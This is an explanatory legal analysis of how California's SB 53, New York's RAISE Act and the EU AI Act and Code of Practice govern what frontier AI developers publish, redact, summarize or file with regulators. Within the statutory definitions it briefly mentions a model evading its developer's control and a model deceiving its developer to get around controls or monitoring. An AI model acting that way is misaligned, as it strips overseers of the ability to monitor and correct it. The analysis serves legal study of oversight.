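# Confidentiality and redaction clauses in frontier AI transparency laws

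## What the three regimes require developers to file and publish

Frontier AI transparency laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable AI models to document how they handle severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers publish some of these documents on their websites and file others with a public authority. The laws' confidentiality and redaction clauses determine how much a developer may withhold from the public and how an authority must protect what it receives.

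A full account of a model's weaknesses and safeguards helps regulators and outside researchers, but it also helps competitors and attackers. Other kinds of regulation face a similar problem. The three regimes balance disclosure and confidentiality differently, partly because they require different documents.

### California

California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun training, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards that total, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. The heavier duties apply only to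 a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most of the paperwork concerns "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

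- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm spread over many small incidents does not count, however large the total. Nor does a fall in share prices.

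The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, receives the confidential filings. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents and publish a basic report when they release a model.

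### New York

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 signed a "chapter amendment" that replaced it. (New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it.) The amendment, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Many summaries still describe the repealed text. A summary is out of date if it treats bill S. 6953-B or A. 6453-B as the operative wording, or says the law takes effect ninety days after signature.

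The new text has the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, and long passages match word for word. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. It differs from SB 53 mostly in supervision. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will run the regime. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

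New York also requires a filing that California does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing the developer's addresses, main owners and three points of contact. The statement contains nothing about risk. The developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

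The office's power to make rules matters more for confidentiality. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, and the statute gives sending safety frameworks to the office as one example. The office could therefore expand what developers must file in New York without new legislation. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

### The European Union

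The EU regime has a binding layer and a voluntary one. The binding layer is the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024), which covers AI in many kinds of products and has a separate chapter for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, a provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, test it adversarially, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against intrusion.

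Article 51 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Commission can change it without new legislation. There is no revenue test, so a company too small for the heavier state duties can still be subject to the full set of duties in Europe.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns those broad duties into specific commitments. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts wrote the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns severe risks, and it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety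 and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but no immunity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, says in its preamble that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show compliance some other way. It is not bound by the commitment to publish safety summaries, which appears only in the Code.

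The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine for an intentional or negligent breach is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The better-known ceiling of €35 million or 7%, which Smuha gives for the Act in general, comes from Article 99, a separate penalty provision. The American maximums are much lower than even the Article 101 ceiling. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion under Article 101, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

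### The four kinds of document

The three regimes use different names, but nearly everything they ask for on severe risk falls into four kinds of document.

A **safety framework** is a developer's standing set of rules. SB 53 requires it to describe how a large frontier developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The New York State Senate text covers the same ten matters but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's law uses only "describes" and "approaches".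 New York's wording gives an enforcer a stronger basis for challenging a vague framework, but the duty has not yet taken effect and no court has interpreted it.

A **report on a model** covers one release. In the two states, this is the transparency report, due by the time the developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may include all this in a system card, the long technical document that many developers already publish at launch. The European counterpart is the Model Report, a much more detailed risk document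 that signatories of the Code give to the AI Office.

The **internal-use summary** exists because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside can try it. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months in both states. In California, the developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York, that state's office must agree to the change.

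An **incident report** follows when something has gone wrong. Both states define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

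The first definition excludes the theft of a model's weights if it has not yet hurt anyone, a surprising gap given how much attention developers must give to protecting weights in their frameworks. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

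| Document | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public; the office may by rule require a copy | Both: full text to the AI Office, and a summary to the public where assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires it |
| Report on a model | Public | Public | Both: Model Report to the AI Office, and a summary to the public on the same condition |
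| Internal-use summary | Regulator | Regulator | No separate document |
| Incident report | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |

The American columns list no document that goes to both the regulator and the public. California's Office of Emergency Services reads the version of a safety framework that the company publishes on its website. Under the European rules, the developer produces a long version for the AI Office and a short one for the public. Californians may therefore see more of a framework than Europeans do, but the Office of Emergency Services routinely receives less than the AI Office.

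### Redaction, summary and official secrecy

Three separate devices keep information from the public under these laws, and commentary often runs them together under the word "confidential".

Both state laws let a developer redact its published documents on certain grounds, including trade secrets. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those grounds allow, so readers can see that something is missing and have some idea what it is.

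When a large frontier developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, but not the assessments themselves. It can reduce a hundred-page test report to two paragraphs without leaving a visible gap. On the wording of both statutes, the duty to explain redactions would not apply, because the developer has removed nothing from a document it was publishing. The developer is instead restrained by the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. In practice, summarizing may matter more than redaction, since it covers the most informative material and requires no justification. The EU Code relies on summaries for everything it has signatories publish.

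Official secrecy rules apply to the authorities that receive developers' information. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. California and New York get a similar result by exempting incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, which otherwise let anyone request documents held by a public body. These rules do not entitle developers to withhold anything from the authority or prevent them from publishing the same material themselves.

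Suppose a large frontier developer in California tests whether a new model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. SB 53 does not require the developer to file or publish the full test report, so it stays inside the company. The transparency report includes a summary of the assessment and its result. If that summary names a laboratory step the model explained unusually well, the developer may redact the sentence to protect public safety, but must disclose that it did so. If the developer also assesses the risk of its own staff using the model, it sends a summary of that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services, and a journalist could not obtain that summary through a public-records request.

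### Legal position in December 2026

SB 53 is already in effect. The RAISE Act has been enacted, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet require developers to file or publish any of the documents above.

Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution, so it could displace either statute. California's SB 53 expressly does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. New York's statute has no such clause, but the constitutional rule still applies to it. Displacing either statute would take an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation, so a voluntary federal testing scheme would not be enough. A court could also block enforcement. Any of these could happen without changing the wording of the state codes, so a reader who consults only the codes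 could miss it. Both laws are severable, meaning that if a court struck down one provision, the rest would stand.

Each state's office may also designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer may then choose to follow that standard instead. New York requires the developer to send the office a copy of each federal report at the same time. California has no such requirement, so its office could fail to receive the report.

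In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that its powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It says it will first use what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

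The secrecy rule in Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Point (b) of the EU AI Act's *Article 113* sets this date for Article 78 and the chapter on general-purpose models, and delays only the fines in Article 101. A widely used website that reproduces the Act wrongly prints 2 August 2026 above its copy of Article 78, although its copy of Article 113 has the correct date. The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left point (b) unchanged. The AI Office has therefore had a statutory duty of confidentiality for as long as providers have owed it information. Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

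## What developers may redact in California and New York

Section 22757.12(f)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code and section 1421(5)(a) of New York's General Business Law allow redaction on the same five grounds, in almost the same words. When a frontier developer publishes documents "to comply with this section", it may make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or that are necessary "to comply with any federal or state law".

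Summaries of these laws tend to leave out some of the grounds for redaction. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, which predates New York's March 2026 amendment, mentions only trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. It omits public safety and compliance with other law, which are both broad grounds, so a reader who relies on such a summary will underestimate how much a developer can redact.

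### Two limits in the wording

Neither statute defines "necessary". As worded, the test is objective, so a developer's sincere belief that a redaction is necessary isn't enough. In practice, though, the developer alone makes the initial decision.

Even without a definition, the word "necessary" rules out some redactions. A redaction has to protect something, so a developer can't justify removing a fact it has already published in a blog post. It should also remove no more than the protection requires, so deleting a whole paragraph isn't necessary if deleting one number would keep the secret safe.

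It is uncertain how strictly a court would apply this, because American courts have sometimes read "necessary" to mean indispensable and sometimes to mean little more than useful. The California Legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency and told courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the strict reading. The New York State Senate text includes the same statement of intent but no such instruction to courts.

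Neither clause requires a developer to weigh its secret against the public's need for the information. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer might redact the entire procedure and still comply fully. The paper discussed the state bills while they were still drafts, but neither state added a public-interest exception before enactment, so the example still holds.

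The phrase "publishes documents to comply with this section" limits the redaction clause to the safety framework, its later revisions with their justifications, and the transparency report. The clause gives a developer no right to redact what it sends to the state. Incident reports come under a separate section in both statutes. California's duty to file internal-use summaries is in the same section as the redaction clause, but a developer "transmits" those summaries rather than publishing them. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, also reads the clause as presumably excluding documents that go only to a government body. Even without a right to redact, a developer can leave much out of the internal-use summaries because it writes them and chooses most of their contents.

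The redaction clause matters little for material that a developer publishes voluntarily. The statutes don't require the parts of a system card that go beyond the transparency report, so a developer can leave out a section on, say, the model's coding ability without relying on any of the five grounds for redaction.

### Trade secrets

Neither statute defines "trade secret", so a court would have to take the definition from other law. For SB 53, the obvious source is California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. New York has no equivalent statute, so its courts use a common-law definition from the 1939 *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has its own definition, which applies when an owner sues under that Act.

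| Source | Information it covers | Value it requires | Secrecy it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code, section 3426.1 | Any information, including a method, technique, process, program or compilation | Actual or potential economic value that comes from its not being generally known | Efforts that are reasonable in the circumstances |
| Federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1839 | Business, scientific, technical or similar information in any form, including methods, procedures and code | The same, and others must not be able to find it out readily by proper means | Reasonable measures by the owner |
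| New York common law | A formula, pattern, device or compilation that a business uses | An advantage over competitors who do not know or use it | No single test; courts weigh several factors, including the owner's precautions and how easily others could duplicate the information |

All three definitions cover much more than source code and model weights. As Hattingh points out, almost any information can qualify if the company treats it as secret and its value depends on competitors not having it. This could include a model's architecture, its training data, the computing power behind it and the company's knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret.

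Testing methods fit easily within the California and federal definitions, which expressly name methods and techniques or procedures. For example, a developer might find an inexpensive way to draw out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. The method would make the developer's risk assessments more accurate, and a competitor could use it to save months of work or improve its own products. The developer would therefore have a good claim to redact the details. It would have no such claim if it had used a published benchmark in the usual way, because competitors already know how to do that.

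Test results are harder to classify. Competitors might learn which training methods worked from a detailed breakdown of scores. They could do much less with a bare conclusion, such as a finding that the model exceeded the developer's own danger threshold for biological weapons. Disclosing that conclusion might put off customers, but a trade secret gets its value from what competitors could do with the information, so a developer would struggle to justify redacting the conclusion as a trade secret.

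New York's definition of a trade secret may also exclude the result of one test on one model, or a method that the developer tried and abandoned, because the *Restatement* distinguishes information that a business uses continuously from information about a single event. California's definition covers information with potential as well as actual value, so it can protect a record of failed experiments. The same redaction could therefore be sound under SB 53 but doubtful under the RAISE Act, even though the two laws' redaction clauses match.

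Uncertainty about what counts as a trade secret favours the developer. Hattingh notes that often only a court case confirms whether something is a trade secret, and until then a company has an incentive to treat every arguable secret as a real one. Companies in other industries have made broad trade secret claims when pressed to disclose the chemicals used in fracking, the ingredients of cigarettes, figures on workforce diversity and the algorithms that American courts consult in sentencing.

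The law firm ZwillGen warned developers against redacting so much that they undercut their own disclosures, and told legal teams to assess which parts of their internal protocols qualify for redaction. In November 2025, seven weeks before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) listed trade secret protection among the questions companies were struggling with.

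Trade secrets have some constitutional protection because American courts treat them as property, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without compensation. Hattingh describes two cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto had given test data to the federal environmental regulator, some of it under a promise of secrecy. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data covered by the promise would be a taking, but publishing data submitted after the promise lapsed would not. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce health risks. No one had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because the law had traditionally allowed it.

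Hattingh worries that an unqualified exemption creates the same kind of expectation for AI developers. If California later wanted developers to publish safety tests they had been redacting for years, the developers could cite SB 53 itself as the reason they expected secrecy. The argument is plausible but might not succeed, because a legislature can say in advance that its rules will change, and courts give less weight to expectations in heavily regulated industries.

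### Cybersecurity, public safety and national security

The statutes set no test for these three grounds beyond "necessary". The expert working group whose report preceded SB 53 made a distinction that a court or developer could use. The group wrote that developers can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, particularly when other models have already shown the same risks. It said they should disclose specific details of "concrete vulnerabilities" carefully, after warning those who can fix them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reproduces an industry letter containing this passage.

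The cybersecurity ground covers only the developer's own cybersecurity, so redacting a weakness in a customer's systems would need another ground. Both statutes require a safety framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft, which puts some of the most sensitive material in a public document. A developer could publish that it encrypts the weights, limits access to a small group of staff and hires outsiders to attempt break-ins. It could redact the layout of its network, or an unrepaired weakness that those outsiders found.

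Public safety is the broadest of the five grounds because the danger can be to anyone. It could cover wording that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, or an unpatched flaw that the model discovered in widely used software. But almost any admission of weakness could help an attacker a little. If a developer discloses that its safeguards failed in one test out of twenty, an attacker learns that repeated attempts might work, but not how to defeat the safeguards. The failure rate is also among the main things a risk assessment is supposed to tell the public. On a strict reading of "necessary", a developer could redact the successful technique but would have to disclose the failure rate.

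National security means the security of the United States, so a threat to an ally alone would not count. A developer might cite national security to redact how well a model attacked a simulated military network, or what the developer learned while testing a model with a defence agency. No government body has to classify the information first or ask for its removal. The developer decides for itself whether to redact, although it may know much less than an intelligence agency about what an adversary already has.

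### Compliance with other law

The legal test for the fifth ground is clearer. A federal or state law must require the redaction, not just permit it. Trade-secret law, for instance, lets a company keep its own secrets but doesn't require it to, so a developer can't use this ground to protect them.

Privacy law might require a developer to remove the names or medical details of people who took part in a test. The federal Atomic Energy Act restricts disclosure of data on nuclear weapon design, and the US government has long held that this restriction covers data that private parties produce. A developer that tested whether its model could help design such a weapon might therefore have to redact the model's best answers. If it held classified material from a joint test with a government laboratory, it could cite both legal compliance and national security as grounds for redaction.

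Neither state's clause lists compliance with foreign law as a ground for redaction. A developer with European staff or customers might have duties under EU data-protection law that conflict with publication. It would then have to justify the redaction on another ground or write the document to avoid the conflict.

### Reasons that do not count

Developers may not redact information because it is embarrassing or because they fear a lawsuit, a fall in the share price or a critical news story. There is also no general exemption for confidential business information. The bill's author told the committee that developers would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property", but the clause does not allow redactions to protect patents or copyrights, which are also intellectual property.

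The restriction is weaker than it looks because the clauses permit a redaction based on what it protects, whatever the developer's motive. For example, a paragraph explaining how testers got past a model's safeguards could both embarrass the developer and help criminals. The developer may remove the part that would help criminals, even if it does so to avoid embarrassment.

Even when a redaction is lawful, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies. For example, a developer might publish a reassuring conclusion but redact the sentence stating that testers examined only an early version of the model. The redaction might protect a real trade secret, but the remaining text could still mislead readers.

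### Licensed material and outside evaluators

The trade-secret ground protects only "the frontier developer's" secrets, yet developers rarely build and test a model alone. Martinez notes that they license data and other proprietary material from third parties, usually under non-disclosure agreements, and that similar agreements probably bind outside testers. An evaluation firm might supply virology questions on the condition that the developer keeps them secret. Publishing the questions would destroy their commercial value. It would also spoil the test, because developers could train later models on them.

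Martinez suggests that a developer could redact such material under the ground that allows redactions to comply with other laws. This argument is strongest for genuine trade secrets, because state and federal trade-secret laws generally forbid a company to disclose a secret it received under a duty of confidence, and both AI statutes leave duties under other laws in force. A developer could also argue that a licensed secret is in some sense its own, since the federal definition of a trade secret's "owner" includes licence holders. This second argument is weaker because neither AI statute adopts the federal definition.

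It is less clear whether developers may redact confidential information that isn't a trade secret. A non-disclosure agreement may cover the price of a test, the identity of the tester or everything the parties discuss. Courts enforce such agreements, but a private contract is not itself a "federal or state law". SB 53 makes an exception only for contracts with federal bodies, and the RAISE Act makes no exception for contracts, so a private agreement probably does not override the duty to publish.

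According to Martinez, a developer may breach its agreement with a partner if it redacts too little and may face state penalties if it redacts too much. The state penalty is capped and applies only if the Attorney General brings a case, while a partner can sue on its own initiative for whatever it lost. A cautious lawyer would therefore usually recommend redacting more.

Many non-disclosure agreements allow disclosures that the law compels. Martinez doubts that the standard wording will always help, because some disclosures under SB 53 are optional. For example, the statute encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but does not require it. A partner could accept that the law compelled a summary of the test but object to the three pages of detail that the developer chose to publish. A developer that volunteers more information therefore takes on more legal risk. Martinez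 recommends that new contracts specifically permit the safety disclosures that the statute requires or allows, and suggests that the parties consider requiring notice before publication.

The transparency report must cover test results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not the evaluator's name, questions or report, so the conflict is narrower than it may appear from the contracts alone. A developer can disclose that an outside firm tested the model's knowledge of virology on a private set of questions, and give the overall result, without revealing anything the firm sells. An agreement that forbids the developer to disclose the result, or that any outside testing took place, directly conflicts with the statute.

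### Vague drafting

A developer does not need to redact a sensitive detail that it never wrote into the document. Suppose a safety framework says the developer will delay a release if the model scores above a certain level on a named test, and the developer redacts the level. Readers can see that something is missing, and the developer has to describe and justify the redaction. If the framework instead says that the developer "considers a range of evaluations when making release decisions", it tells readers less than the redacted version does, but nothing appears to be missing and the developer does not have to explain the omission.

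Under California's SB 53, a framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nothing in SB 53 would stop a large company from publishing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

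That is probably a correct reading of the text, but the outcome is unlikely. Few companies would want to publish such a sentence, and a company that did more than it admitted would be making a false statement about its risk management. Vague text is a more realistic problem. The penalties encourage it, because a large frontier developer can be liable for failing to comply with its own framework. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is very hard to break, whereas a developer that promises to delay a release at a score of 60% plainly breaks its promise if it releases the model at 61%.

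In the letter that the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations welcomed amendments that had changed the level of detail required in a framework. They argued that not requiring developers to disclose sensitive information was more effective than making them justify redactions. This is reasonable from a company's point of view, because a badly drafted redaction can't leak information that was never in the document. But without a redaction, readers have no sign that something is missing, and an enforcer has no specific claim to examine.

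Vague drafting is harder to defend in New York, where a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Handling a topic means acting on it, while the approach that California asks about can be just an attitude or an intention. For example, to describe how it decides whether to release a model, a developer in California might state that senior staff review safety test results before launch. In New York, it would probably have to explain who reviews which results, what they compare them with and what happens if they disagree. However, the requirement for detail applies only to the framework. For the transparency report, both states ask for "summaries", which can be short and general.

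More detailed frameworks also contain more confidential information, so New York's rule could lead to more redactions than California's. Readers might take those redactions as a sign of greater secrecy even though the remaining text is more informative. For the same reason, counting redactions is a poor way to compare developers, since a company with none may have included nothing confidential to begin with.

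Americans for Responsible Innovation had cited an earlier version of the RAISE Act as a stronger alternative because it required developers to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. New York dropped those requirements when it rewrote the law to resemble California's. The remaining duty is to describe practices in detail, and a developer with poor practices can meet it by describing them accurately.

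California may still end up requiring more detail than its wording suggests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation. The Office of Emergency Services has no general rulemaking power, so the standard would have to come from informal guidance or from the cases the Attorney General chooses to bring. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail". A developer that keeps a single framework for both states will have to write it to New York's standard from 1 January 2027, which would give Californians the more detailed version too.

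## Public summaries under the EU Code of Practice

Unlike the state laws, which let developers redact the documents they publish, the EU Code relies on public summaries. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers these summaries in one paragraph, Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to both the Framework and the Model Report.

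### When a signatory must publish

Signatories must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The word "if" means a signatory may not have to publish anything, and "insofar as" limits how much it must include when it does. Public interest in how a company manages its risks is not enough on its own to require publication.

The Code does not define "necessary" or specify who decides, so the signatory makes the initial decision and the AI Office can disagree. If the AI Office's ability to assess the risks from the full documents made publication unnecessary, the measure would never apply and its exemptions would have no purpose, because the AI Office is always entitled to those documents. The chapter also calls for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

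Publication can serve that aim. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a risk assessment only if they can see it, and a company that builds a product on the model can add its own safeguards if it knows where the model's safeguards are weak. It is harder to show that publication is necessary for these purposes and not merely useful. The word "necessary" causes the same difficulty in the state laws.

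Measure 10.2 also sets no deadline for publishing the summary. A signatory must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but it could publish the summary weeks later. A signatory that decides not to publish it doesn't have to announce that decision. If there is no summary, an outsider can't tell whether the company thought it unnecessary, relied on an exemption or is late.

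### What a summary must contain

The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations in place. Under the chapter's glossary, lists introduced by "including" are minimums, so the summary might have to cover more for a particular risk.

The measure sets no such minimum for a Framework. The full Framework must define the risk tiers, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards, and estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. A signatory could publish a summary that omits both. SB 53, by contrast, requires a large frontier developer to publish its thresholds, subject to redaction.

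Signatories may also remove information for two purposes, one of which is "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations". For example, a signatory could disclose that it filters dangerous chemistry questions but leave out the phrasing that gets past the filter. Unlike the state laws, the measure does not expressly require that a removal be "necessary" to protect anything.

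The other purpose is to protect "sensitive commercial information", which the Code does not define. This phrase is probably wider than "trade secret". EU law, like California's, protects a trade secret only if its secrecy gives it commercial value, whereas "sensitive" seems to require only that disclosure would cause some commercial harm. The Code's Transparency chapter refers to "confidential business information or trade secrets", as reproduced on vice-chair Alexander Zacherl's website (Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*). The Code's drafters could therefore have used the narrower term here, although a different working group wrote that chapter.

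The difference could matter when a developer finds that its model has crossed a danger threshold. The developer would struggle to claim that finding as a trade secret, but under the Code, the prospect of lost sales might be enough to make it commercially sensitive. A signatory could probably still withhold only the exact score and not the entire finding, because the measure requires a high-level description of its results.

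One could argue for a narrower reading in which signatories may remove information only "to the extent required by Union law", because the chapter's recitals preserve obligations of commercial confidentiality only to that extent. However, that recital concerns duties to keep information confidential, whereas Measure 10.2 permits signatories to withhold it.

A signatory often won't need either ground for removal, because it can leave a detail out of a summary for any reason, including to avoid embarrassment, unless publishing that detail is necessary to deal with a systemic risk.

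### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A signatory does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already qualifies as safe. It can skip the Framework summary only if all its models meet this test. The exemption would suit a smaller, cheaper version of a model whose risks the company has already assessed.

Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, the signatory starts by choosing a "safe reference model" that meets three conditions:

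- The model reached the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or its provider has completed the full risk process, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
- The signatory knows enough about the model. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for other companies' models if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
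- There is no other reasonable ground to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model qualifies if:

- the signatory foresees no materially different scenario in which the model could cause the harm;
- the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, ignoring negligible error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
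- no known difference between the models, such as in their design, behaviour or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The signatory must allow a safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to treat the newer model as fully subject to the Code.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if its developer never wrote a Model Report for it. The public might then have no risk summary for either model. This gap matters less for the most capable new models, which are unlikely to score as low as a model from mid-2025.

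Small increases in capability could also add up over several generations of models. A signatory could compare each new model with the previous one, provided the previous one had completed the full risk process, and Appendix 2 doesn't limit the total increase. The AI Office can check for this because the signatory must justify each comparison in the Model Report, but the public summary doesn't have to include that justification.

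Appendix 2 applies the test to one risk at a time, but Measure 10.2 doesn't specify whether a model must pass it for every risk. Measure 7.6, which exempts some models from six-monthly updates to their Model Reports, requires them to pass for "each identified systemic risk". The same reading makes sense for publication, because otherwise no summary could be required for a model that was no better than its predecessor at cyberattacks but much better at helping to make biological weapons.

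### What the public version can leave out

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out the contents of a full Model Report. The table compares them with the minimum a summary must contain when a signatory has to publish one.

| Part of the Model Report | Full version | Minimum public summary |
|---|---|---|
| The model (7.1) | Its design, capabilities, training, uses and versions; the principles it should follow; its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message) | Nothing specified |
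| Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | A detailed justification for accepting the risk, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision | Nothing specified |
| Risk assessment (7.3) | Risk estimates; all relevant evaluation results and the methods behind them; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | High-level description of the results |
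| Safeguards (7.3) | All safety and security mitigations, the limitations of the safety mitigations, and the attackers that the security measures should stop | High-level description of the mitigations |
| Plans (7.3) | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ | Nothing specified |
| Outside reports (7.4) | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality duties allow | Nothing specified |
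| Wider changes (7.5) | Developments that alter the risk landscape, such as a much more efficient architecture or reasoning that humans find harder to read | Nothing specified |

The most serious omission is the justification for accepting the risk. Without it, readers can learn that a company considers its model safe enough to release, but not why or what would change that judgment.

Suppose a signatory tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. Measure 3.4 allows the company to express its risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". The public summary could state that the risk is moderate and that the company filters the model's answers and monitors accounts. The AI Office would also receive the scores, any comparison with human performance, a description of how testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and the company's reasons for accepting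 a moderate risk. Without that information, the public couldn't check whether "moderate" was a fair conclusion.

The random samples help prevent a company from reporting only the transcripts that make its model look safe. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. In the public summary, however, the company may include examples it chose itself or none at all.

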